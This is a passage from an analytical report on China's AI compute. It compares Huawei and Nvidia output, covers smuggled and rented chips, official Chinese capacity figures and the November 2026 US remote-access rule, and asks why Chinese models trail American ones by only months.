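Smuggling more HBM would narrow the gap, but even an implausible amount would leave a large one. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

### How much China could make by 2030

Epoch AI's optimistic case has Chinese companies processing 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and using 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

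Huawei's output would equal a smaller share of Nvidia's 2030 output, at 5 to 8 percent if Nvidia's output grew by half each year after 2028 and 3 to 4.5 percent if it doubled each year. The wafer assumption is also generous. Epoch AI cites another estimate of China's DRAM capacity, 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030, which would lower the result to between 8 and 13 million H100e.

Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would make only Ascend 980s in 2030 and guessed the chip's specifications before Huawei's new figures appeared. Its guess about the memory was right, but Huawei now plans an FP8 rate 10 percent lower than the guess implies, which would reduce the estimate to 11 to 16 million H100e. The planned FP4 rate is 75 percent higher than Epoch AI assumed, so the estimate would rise substantially for developers who can use FP4.

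Patel and colleagues are more optimistic about the logic supply. They estimate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. The 80,000 wafers a month they forecast for 2027 would be enough for about 32 million Ascend 950s a year, if 58 percent of dies and 80 percent of packages worked. Those chips would equal 16 million H100e, about 70 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2026 but a sixth of that expected in 2028.

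To reach that total, China would have to stop making phone chips and other products on the same lines. It would also need far more memory than it can make. At 96 GB each, the chips would require about 3 billion GB of HBM, roughly 11 times what Epoch AI's figures imply Huawei will get from Chinese suppliers in 2028. Logic could become a constraint in Epoch AI's 2030 case too. At the 950's compute per wafer, 12 to 18 million H100e would take 60,000 to 90,000 wafers a month.

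China's HBM production could grow faster than Epoch AI expects. Patel and colleagues think China could make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers. Thirty million 24 GB stacks would be enough for about 6 million 950DTs after packaging losses, or 3 million H100e. That is three times Epoch AI's estimate for 2028, but only 3 percent of Nvidia's output.

They have some grounds for expecting rapid progress. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024. When they wrote in September 2025, it could still buy important machines from Japan. They correctly predicted that CXMT would probably be able to make HBM3E in 2026, although its yield is still low. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. If that investment produced a Chinese alternative to the most advanced lithography machines before 2030, SMIC could make denser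 chips, and Epoch AI's forecast of a steady lag would probably be too pessimistic about China.

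## Compute made in China, installed in China and used by Chinese firms

The 26-fold gap for 2026 compares only the chips that Huawei and Nvidia make in one year. Chinese companies also use chips that they bought from foreign makers or rent abroad, so "China's compute" can mean any of three totals:

- compute made in China, meaning the chips that Chinese companies produce
- installed compute, meaning the chips running in China, whoever made them
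- accessible compute, meaning all the chips Chinese companies use, including those they rent abroad

A Huawei chip in a Shanghai data centre counts towards all three measures. An Nvidia chip in the same building counts towards installed and accessible compute. An Nvidia chip in Malaysia that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents from a cloud provider counts only towards accessible compute.

ChinaTalk's spring 2026 newsletter article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips from each source. The table gives its estimates in H100-equivalents.

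| Source of compute | Median, H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| All | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total is too wide. ChinaTalk seems to have added the four lower ends together and the four upper ends together, but the four estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low.

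These figures show why the gap depends so much on the definition. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) uses Epoch AI data to estimate that American companies sold about 20 million H100e of chips from 2022 to the end of 2025. Adding Chinese chips brings the world total to about 20.9 million H100e, which the next table divides in three ways.

| Definition | China, million H100e | Everyone else, million H100e | Gap |
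|---|---|---|---|
| Made | 0.9 | 20.0 | 22 |
| Installed | 1.8 | 19.1 | 10.5 |
| Accessible | 2.8 | 18.1 | 6.4 |

Counting several years of production instead of one changes the gap little, from 26 to 22. Imports matter much more, because half of the compute in China comes from foreign chips, and including them halves the gap. Including rented chips then reduces it by another 40 percent. The last two rows compare China with the rest of the world, so the gap with the United States alone was smaller.

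A second article at ChinaTalk, by Nick Corvino, started from demand and also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. Corvino estimated that Chinese companies need at least 558,000 H100e to train and serve their models. He then assumed that only 20 percent of the fleet's capacity is in use on average, because the other chips are in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

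The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the result depends heavily on the 20 percent utilisation figure. The same demand would imply 1.9 million H100e at 30 percent and 3.7 million at 15 percent. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives an official utilisation rate of 71.4 percent for Chinese computing facilities, which would imply fewer than 800,000. But that rate also covers ordinary computing, and it may count capacity as used once a customer has rented it.

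### Pilz and Khan's comparison with the United States

In December 2026, Pilz and Khan published *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a direct comparison of the two countries for IFP. They count compute by the location of the chips and by the home country of the companies that use them. They also compare the top five AI developers in each country.

| What is compared | American lead |
|---|---|
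| Chips located in each country | 11 to 1 |
| Chips used by each country's companies | 8.1 to 1 |
| Top five developers, by throughput | 10 to 1 |
| Top five developers, by memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |

Chinese companies use about 2 million B300-equivalents of compute, with 1.3 million in China and about 670,000, a third of the total, abroad. Counting the compute abroad raises China's total by half, which alone would reduce the American lead from 11 times to about 7.3 times. The lead falls only to 8.1 times because American companies also use chips abroad, which makes their total about 10 percent larger than the compute in the United States.

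The 1.3 million B300-equivalents in China convert to about 3.4 million H100e at FP16, nearly twice the 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's count. Growth could explain most of the difference. Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies will make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. If smuggling continued at ChinaTalk's estimated rate for 2025, it would add 300,000 more. Together these would raise the total from 1.8 million to 3.2 million by the end of the year.

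The US lead is larger for the top five developers than for all companies, which suggests that compute is more concentrated among top developers in the United States than in China. But the difference is well within the margin of error, since Pilz and Khan's 80 percent interval for the top five developers ranges from 6:1 to 18:1.

The US lead is smaller measured by memory bandwidth (6.2 to 1) than by throughput (10 to 1), partly because of the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. The H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's throughput but more memory bandwidth, at 4 TB/s. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. Together, these chips are equivalent to 224,000 H100s by throughput and 1.8 million by bandwidth. As with yearly output, the bandwidth ratio is more relevant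 to serving models, and the throughput ratio is more relevant to training.

Every ratio that includes rented compute relies on guesses about who the customers are. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none gave a figure. All these comparisons also use peak performance, so lower utilisation on Ascend chips would widen the effective gap.

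Other recent estimates are close to Pilz and Khan's. Parrack (2026) uses an American advantage of 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

### Grunewald's forecast and the H200

In early 2026, the AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents of compute that year, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. He left out rented compute because the companies that rent it do not own the chips. The amounts in the table are his percentages multiplied by the total.

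| Source | Share | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of Nvidia's H200 | about 60% | 192,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | about 25% | 80,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends that foreign factories make for intermediaries | about 15% | 48,000 |

Most of the forecast depended on the H200, which the Trump administration had decided in December 2025 to allow into China. An H200 has the same throughput as an H100, so 192,000 B300-equivalents would be about 490,000 H200s measured by FP16 throughput, or 650,000 measured by TPP.

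The H200s were slow to arrive. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its count because nobody had confirmed them and they seemed to be stuck in "regulatory limbo". King wrote in May that each sale still needed approval and that licences reportedly allowed no more than 75,000 chips per customer. Seven to nine customers would have to buy the full 75,000 to reach Grunewald's figure. Without any H200s, Grunewald's forecast falls to 128,000 B300-equivalents.

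Grunewald's estimate for Huawei now looks too low. Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100e for 2026 is about 350,000 B300-equivalents, more than he expected from all sources combined. Like Patel and colleagues, he expected the HBM shortage to limit production, but the 950PR probably avoids it. An IFP estimate that Feith cites was similarly low, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents.

Grunewald's total could still be roughly right. If no H200s arrived and Huawei made as much as Epoch AI expects, China would acquire about 400,000 B300-equivalents, including the 48,000 he estimates from smuggling and foreign factories. That is a quarter more than his central estimate and well within his range. But Chinese chips would make up most of the total, instead of a quarter as in his estimate.

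### How many chips China has smuggled in

ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled compute covers 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle before then because they could legally buy the A800 and H800, which had slower links than the A100 and H100 but about the same throughput.

For 2024, ChinaTalk uses an estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with a 90 percent range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk assumes that the chips were mostly H100s and H200s and counts each as one H100e.

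ChinaTalk ran its own simulation for 2025, drawing each uncertain input at random 200,000 times. The median was 312,000 H100e, with a range of 176,000 to 565,000. Smuggled chips were more powerful that year because they included Nvidia's B200, and Chinese companies could no longer buy the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China illegally in one quarter.

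ChinaTalk's median estimate was 240,000 H100e until news broke of an alleged plan by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. ChinaTalk then raised its lower limit for smuggling, which increased the median by 30 percent. Other undiscovered cases of that size would raise it further.

SemiAnalysis estimates that China has 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips. An H100 server draws up to 1.28 kW per chip, so 1.5 GW could power about 1.2 million H100s. The same power could run about 750,000 B200s in Nvidia's racks, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. Both 1.2 million and 1.7 million are far above ChinaTalk's median for smuggled compute, though the lower figure is within its range.

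Part of the difference may come from the word "restricted", which could include the 1.9 million A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia sold to China before the United States restricted each model. If those chips and their servers draw an average of 780 watts per chip, they would account for the whole 1.5 GW. The SemiAnalysis figure is therefore not clear evidence that China has smuggled in more than a million H100e.

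### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

Export controls long restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips elsewhere. King estimates that Chinese companies were renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e in May 2026.

The upper end is the most compute Chinese companies could in theory have rented. King starts with the 20 million H100e that American chip companies had sold by the end of 2025 and subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that cloud providers set aside for leading American AI developers leaves about 11 million, and further adjustments bring the figure to 9 million. To reach it, Chinese companies would have had to rent every available chip, leaving none for ordinary customers.

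The lower end comes from journalists' reports of specific deals, and King thinks the real amount is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's median of about 1 million H100e also starts from known projects but adds an allowance for undiscovered ones. Pilz and Khan's figure is 670,000, the same number as King's, but it is in B300-equivalents rather than H100e. At FP16 it equals 1.7 million H100e, which is two and a half times King's figure and near the top of ChinaTalk's range.

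A few large sites account for much of this compute. The biggest variable in ChinaTalk's simulation is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. Grunewald, citing SemiAnalysis, wrote that the two companies' largest cluster in Southeast Asia might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by summer 2026. That would be more than a third of Pilz and Khan's total for all Chinese companies abroad.

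### China's official total of 1,882 exaflops

The Chinese government publishes a number that looks much larger. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, put China's intelligent computing capacity as of the end of March 2026 at 1,882 exaflops (EFLOPS), according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). One exaflops is 10^18 operations per second.

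Zhang's figure is in FP16, judging by others in the same series. A research institute under the ministry gives 788 exaflops at FP16 for June 2025 in CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025 年）* (2025). A Chinese-language report from Xinhua gives 2,185 exaflops, also at FP16, for June 2026 and says that this was 177 percent more than a year earlier. Increasing 788 by 177 percent gives 2,183, so the two reports evidently use the same measure. Dividing Zhang's total by the H100's FP16 rate gives:

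(1,882 × 10^18) ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 million H100e

This is within 5 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e installed in China. The official total describes computing capacity in China, so the comparable estimate is 1.8 million, not the 2.8 million that includes rented chips.

China's claimed total of 1,882 exaflops looks implausible mainly when compared with supercomputer rankings. Particle.news' *China Claims 1,882 Exaflops of AI Compute, Far Above Public Tallies* cites experts who think a Top500-style total would be only 120 to 230 exaflops. The Top500 tests machines on 64-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is about 15 times slower than at FP16. If all of China's AI chips were H100s, 1,882 exaflops at FP16 would be about 127 exaflops at 64 bits. China has also submitted fewer machines to such rankings in recent years, and many AI chips are in cloud data centres that are never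 entered.

The growth of the official total is harder to explain. The table's figure for the end of 2025 comes from a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out. This figure is also assumed to be in FP16.

| Date | Official total, exaflops | Million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 |
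| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 |

In the second half of 2025, the official total rose by about 800,000 H100e. Outside estimates of Chinese production and smuggling come to only about 500,000 for six months. Some of the increase may have come from H20s that companies had bought earlier, or from existing data centres that the ministry had not counted before. Since then the official total has grown by about 300,000 H100e a quarter, which is in line with the outside estimates.

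The official total could still be too high or too low. Operators who report Nvidia's sparse rates would count those chips' compute double, but operators may also leave out smuggled chips. These errors would partly cancel out, so the official total's close match with ChinaTalk's count does not prove that either has the right mix of chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November 2026 the US government issued a rule targeting Chinese firms' rental of US AI chips overseas. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on chip shipments. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would take effect in 90 days. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*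 (2026), a law firm's more detailed account, gives the effective date as 19 November, the day the rule was published.

The main provision requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Hong Kong or Macau, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore would count. The provision affects the compute that Chinese companies can access, but not the chips already installed in China.

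Morrison Foerster reports that exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because the US government sees a risk that buyers there will divert them. If the requirement reduces smuggling, installed compute in China will grow more slowly. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Oracle would presumably qualify for this exemption in Malaysia, but it would still need a licence under the main provision for chips that serve ByteDance on a significant scale.

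The rule also makes it harder for foreign foundries and packaging companies to work for chip designers that the US government has not approved. These companies must presume that an advanced logic chip from such a designer is subject to the strictest controls, and the rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. Huawei obtained its TSMC dies through an intermediary, so this provision could reduce the number of chips that Chinese companies make with foreign dies.

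Based on Pilz and Khan's figures, if the main provision cut Chinese companies off from all 670,000 B300-equivalents abroad, their accessible compute would fall by a third and the American lead would rise from 8.1:1 to about 12:1. If they lost half, the lead would rise to nearly 10:1. The loss will be smaller if the government grants many licences, if it sets a high threshold for "significant" compute, or if cloud providers do not identify their customers' parent companies.

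## Whether capacity rather than chip generation decides access to frontier training

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas of the Washington think tank CSIS argues that compute is the right measure of the AI competition between the United States and China, and that the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough of it for at least one lab to match American ones. In that view, China's difficulty in making denser chips matters less if it can gather enough weaker ones to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The argument can be laid out in four premises:

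1. A training run needs a certain number of operations, and no particular generation of chip.
2. A developer can pool weaker chips to perform those operations.
3. The number of chips a country makes or obtains limits the pool.
4. Experiments, rival labs and users draw on the same pool.

If all four hold, capacity decides who can train frontier models. But capacity in this sense includes chip performance, which on a logarithmic scale accounts for more than half of Huawei's 26-fold gap with Nvidia in 2026. The argument therefore shows only that a country can make up for old chips by using more of them, and China is also short of chips.

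### How many chips a training run takes

The number of chips depends on the size of the run and on how long the developer is willing to wait:

chips = operations ÷ (throughput × utilisation × time)

The largest run in Epoch AI's data is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer wants to repeat it in 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, on chips that achieve 30 percent of their peak. An Ascend 950DT has a headline rate of 10^15 operations per second at FP8, so:

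chips = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.30 × 7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 214,000

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a frontier run one year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10^27 operations. The table applies the formula to Grok 4's run and to this larger one.

| Chip and format | Peak, trillion operations per second | Chips for 5 × 10^26 | Chips for 2.5 × 10^27 |
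|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, FP8 | 1,000 | 214,000 | 1.07 million |
| Ascend 910C, FP16 | 780 | 275,000 | 1.37 million |
| Nvidia H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 108,000 | 540,000 |
| Nvidia B300, FP8 | 5,000 | 43,000 | 214,000 |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, and two thirds of them could repeat Grok 4's training run. But at 20 percent utilisation, which is closer to what Huawei's chips have achieved on some large models, the run would take all 320,000. A developer who had to train at FP16 would need 390,000. Training for 180 days instead of 90 would halve the number of chips needed but delay the model by three months.

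One year's production of 950DTs would not be enough for the larger run. The run would take 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which is as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 across both versions. Of those, 70 percent are 950PRs, which Huawei does not sell for training.

The fivefold trend may overstate the size of current runs. ずんこ。 (2026) reported in *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. If OpenAI used 100,000 B300s for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation, the run took about 1.2 × 10^27 operations, half of what the trend predicts. Repeating that run would still take 500,000 Ascend 950DTs.

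China's total compute pool is much larger than a year's worth of 950DTs. Pilz and Khan estimate that Chinese companies use about 2 million B300-equivalents at home and abroad. Grok 4's training run would occupy 2 percent of that for 90 days, and the larger run would occupy 11 percent. A run five times larger still would take more than half of today's pool. China's pool will grow in the meantime, but probably not fivefold in a year.

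Growth in the size of training runs could slow as well. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training times, and developers can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely. If runs stop getting longer, developers will need to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

The formula leaves out memory. A growing part of training is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Producing these answers is the same work as serving users, and memory bandwidth often limits how fast it can be done. A B300 has only twice the bandwidth of a 950DT, so replacing a B300 in this part of training might take fewer than the five 950DTs that the table implies.

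A company can also run out of money before it runs out of chips. The H100 run in the table takes 234 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak throughput as the H100. The run would cost between $350 million and $700 million at that price. Two Chinese start-ups spent less than that on all their research compute over a year: Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to mid-2025, and MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025. Neither could have paid for Grok 4's run at those prices, even if the chips had been available.

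### Models trained on Chinese chips

Developers have trained large models on Chinese chips, but with far fewer than the table lists as required. In January 2024 the Chinese company iFlytek released Spark 3.5, reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on domestic hardware. It released a reasoning model, Spark X1, a year later. These models were exceptions; Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western chips.

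The best-documented large model trained on Chinese chips is the 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE, which Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascends at 30 percent utilisation. Even if all of them had been 910Cs, 90 days at that utilisation would provide only 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about 2 percent of the total used to train Grok 4. Matching Grok 4's total in the same time and at the same utilisation would take 46 times as many 910Cs.

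A larger system is harder to run, because more parts can fail and more data has to cross slow links. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary by the compute researcher Lennart Heim, estimates that replacing a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which matches the difference in the chips' FP16 throughput. The Chinese cluster would use about 440 MW and the Nvidia one about 200 MW, assuming the same power per chip as in CloudMatrix and Nvidia's GB200 rack. Heim also expects the engineering to be more complex, and considers Nvidia's software and networking unmatched for clusters of this size.

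DeepSeek's experience suggests that having the chips is not enough. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the company had tried to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 model, on Ascends. It could not complete a successful run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, so it went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascends for serving models. This was one company's attempt with chips and software from 2025, and Huawei did train Pangu Ultra MoE on Ascends, though it knows its own hardware better than any customer does.

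Model releases in 2026 have added more evidence about serving models on Ascends than about training them. Huawei helped DeepSeek prepare its V4 model to run on Ascends before the April release. *2028* (2026), by the American AI company Anthropic, cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips banned from sale to China. Sun and colleagues' 505-billion-parameter run on 384 Ascend 910Cs was only a demonstration.

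In July 2026, Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, also wanted more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, which it planned to make much larger than Kimi K3, according to Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

DeepSeek's reported plan to deploy at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs could provide a better test. If DeepSeek trained on all of them for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation, they would perform 3.7 × 10^26 operations, three quarters of Grok 4's training total. However, the chips are reportedly meant for running models, and DeepSeek would be taking half of Huawei's 950DTs for the year.

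There is evidence that thousands of Chinese chips can be pooled for one training run, but not yet that hundreds of thousands can. Whether they can would matter much more if Chinese companies lost the access they now have to Nvidia chips.

### What else uses the chips

Training a single model takes a small part of a country's compute, which is how Heim explains why China still produces competitive models under export controls. Heim argues that a shortage of chips instead limits how many Chinese companies can work at the frontier, how many models they can train at the same time and how many people can use them.

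Data on AI companies' spending supports the claim about experiments. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on the final training runs of their released models with their total spending on compute for research and development.

| Company | Research and development compute, million dollars | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% |
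| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% |

The rest went to smaller test runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to estimate utilisation and rental prices, and in MiniMax's case also the cost of training its video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent. The shares also measure spending, and experiments probably make up a smaller share of the operations because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

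Serving users takes another large part. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its products. If final runs still took about a tenth of the research half, they used around 5 percent of the company's compute. A developer with the same habits that trained one model of Grok 4's size a year would need, on average:

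108,000 H100e × (90 ÷ 365) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 530,000 H100e

That is about 60 percent of the compute Huawei will produce in 2026, although the run would use only 12 percent of that compute for three months. One run of 2.5 × 10^27 operations a year would require about 2.7 million H100e, nearly all the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025.

The same Epoch AI estimates show that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.7 million H100e, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1 million and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, 0.6 million. Their combined 6.1 million was more than twice ChinaTalk's total for China. All the compute available to Chinese companies was about one and a half times what OpenAI alone used.

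Chinese labs have already had to choose between research and customers. Shen's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand exceeded its compute. After Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, users complained that they reached their limits after a few complex tasks. In one developer's test, described in Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026), the old subscription allowed about 1.94 times as much use as the new one. Huxiu also reports that Chinese models processed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025. Demand for serving models has therefore grown much faster than China's supply of chips.

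A company that follows others may need fewer experiments than OpenAI because it can read published papers, study the leaders' models and skip ideas that failed. Denain and Wu point out that such a company should spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs. MiniMax's figure fits that prediction but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. To the extent it is true, experiments use less of China's compute than the OpenAI comparison implies, at least until a Chinese lab wants to lead.

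### Putting a nation's chips into one project

If rival labs and users compete for the same chips, a government could give most of the chips to a single lab. Harithas thinks this is China's most likely response. *Securing the AGI Laurel* says China already has enough chips to match a training run on 100,000 GPUs, and might keep up as American clusters grow to 300,000 or 500,000.

*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, estimates how far China could narrow the gap by pooling its chips. It puts the American share of the world's advanced AI chips at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. In its scenario, China puts two thirds of its chips into a national project, which gives that project 10 percent of the world's compute. American compute stays divided among companies, and the leading one has 15 to 20 percent. The United States as a whole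 has five times China's compute, but its leading company has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's national project.

More recent figures give a similar result. A Chinese project with two thirds of the compute in Pilz and Khan's estimate would have 1.3 million B300-equivalents, or about 3.4 million H100e, almost twice what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, and its fleet had quadrupled in each of the two previous years. If the fleet grew three- to fourfold in 2026, it would reach 5 to 7 million H100e by the end of the year, which is 1.5 to 2 times the size of the Chinese project.

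Pooling would leave Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the rest to share the remaining third with everyone in China who uses AI. The pooled chips would also be a mix of Ascends and several generations of Nvidia chips spread across many sites, with a third of the total abroad, outside Beijing's direct control. It would be easier to use them for many experiments at once than for one enormous training run.

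In 2022 China launched the National Unified Computing Power Network, a national programme to connect its data centres so that customers can rent capacity across the country. The programme does not give most of that capacity to one lab. AI Futures Project expected such concentration to begin in 2026, but late that year Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek were still competing and looking for chips separately.

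### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The best evidence against the argument is the quality of Chinese models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December 2026. Yet Pilz and Khan estimate that the top five American developers have ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones.

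A tenfold gap should mean a much longer lag if training compute alone determined quality. With frontier runs growing fivefold a year, a lab whose runs are a tenth of the size would be behind by:

lag = ln(10) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 1.4 years, or 17 months

A lag of three months would correspond to runs only 1.5 times smaller. Something has to account for the difference between 1.5 and 10.

Part of the answer may be that Chinese labs put more of their compute into final training runs. If every Chinese lab put in 22.6 percent, as MiniMax does, and every American lab put in 9.6 percent, as OpenAI does, a tenfold gap in research compute would shrink to a 4.3-fold gap in the size of final runs, and the expected lag would be 11 months. With Z.ai's share instead of MiniMax's, the lag would be about 15 months.

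Shared progress shortens the lag further. Suppose that new methods make each operation three times as useful every year, and that Chinese labs adopt them immediately. The leader's effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, so an 11-month lag becomes:

lag = ln(4.3) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.54 years, or about 6 months

This is only an illustration, since the threefold rate is an assumption and no lab adopts every idea at once. But it shows that a lag of several months is compatible with a tenfold compute gap, even if Chinese labs have no special advantage.

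One such advantage could be efficiency. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese labs emphasize it more because they have less compute. They rely on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In DeepSeek-R1, this cuts the operations per token to about one eighteenth of what using all the parameters would take. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also found ways to process long texts with less compute, and Moonshot built a model to run with 4-bit numbers.

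These methods lower the compute needed for a model of a given quality, but they help American labs too once Chinese labs publish them. They can explain a small lag only if Chinese labs are ahead in efficiency or get more out of the same ideas. Anthropic argues that more compute also helps a lab improve efficiency, because a lab with more chips can test more ideas and find more improvements. AI Futures Project agrees and adds that methods leak between labs so quickly that neither country can keep a large lead in them.

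Leading developers can less easily benefit from distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers collected from a more capable one. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models, according to Anthropic. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

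The most direct evidence that distillation matters is a delay at Z.ai, which had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the project blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This evidence comes from one unnamed source and concerns only one model. Chan considers distillation a serious problem but doubts that it fully explains China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese labs have published real innovations of their own.

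Renting and smuggling chips also helps Chinese labs keep up, which supports the argument about capacity. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The tenfold gap already includes an estimate of rented compute. If the labs rent more than Pilz and Khan estimate, the real gap is smaller, and it is less surprising that the labs keep up.

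The effects of export controls may also be delayed. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October 2026, before the US government restricted remote access to its chips. Huawei was still using stockpiled foreign memory that year, and many labs still had Nvidia chips they had bought legally. Heim expected the controls to have more effect as training clusters grew. This remains a prediction, because the lag has not clearly grown so far. Chan put it at "several months or more" in April 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is no longer than that.

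A short lag is evidence against the claim that a lack of chips already keeps China from training near-frontier models. It is weaker evidence against Heim's version, since a country can have one excellent model and still be unable to serve it widely, a problem Moonshot had in 2026.

### What losing overseas chips would do

The restrictions on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026 provide a more direct test. The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The restrictions could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

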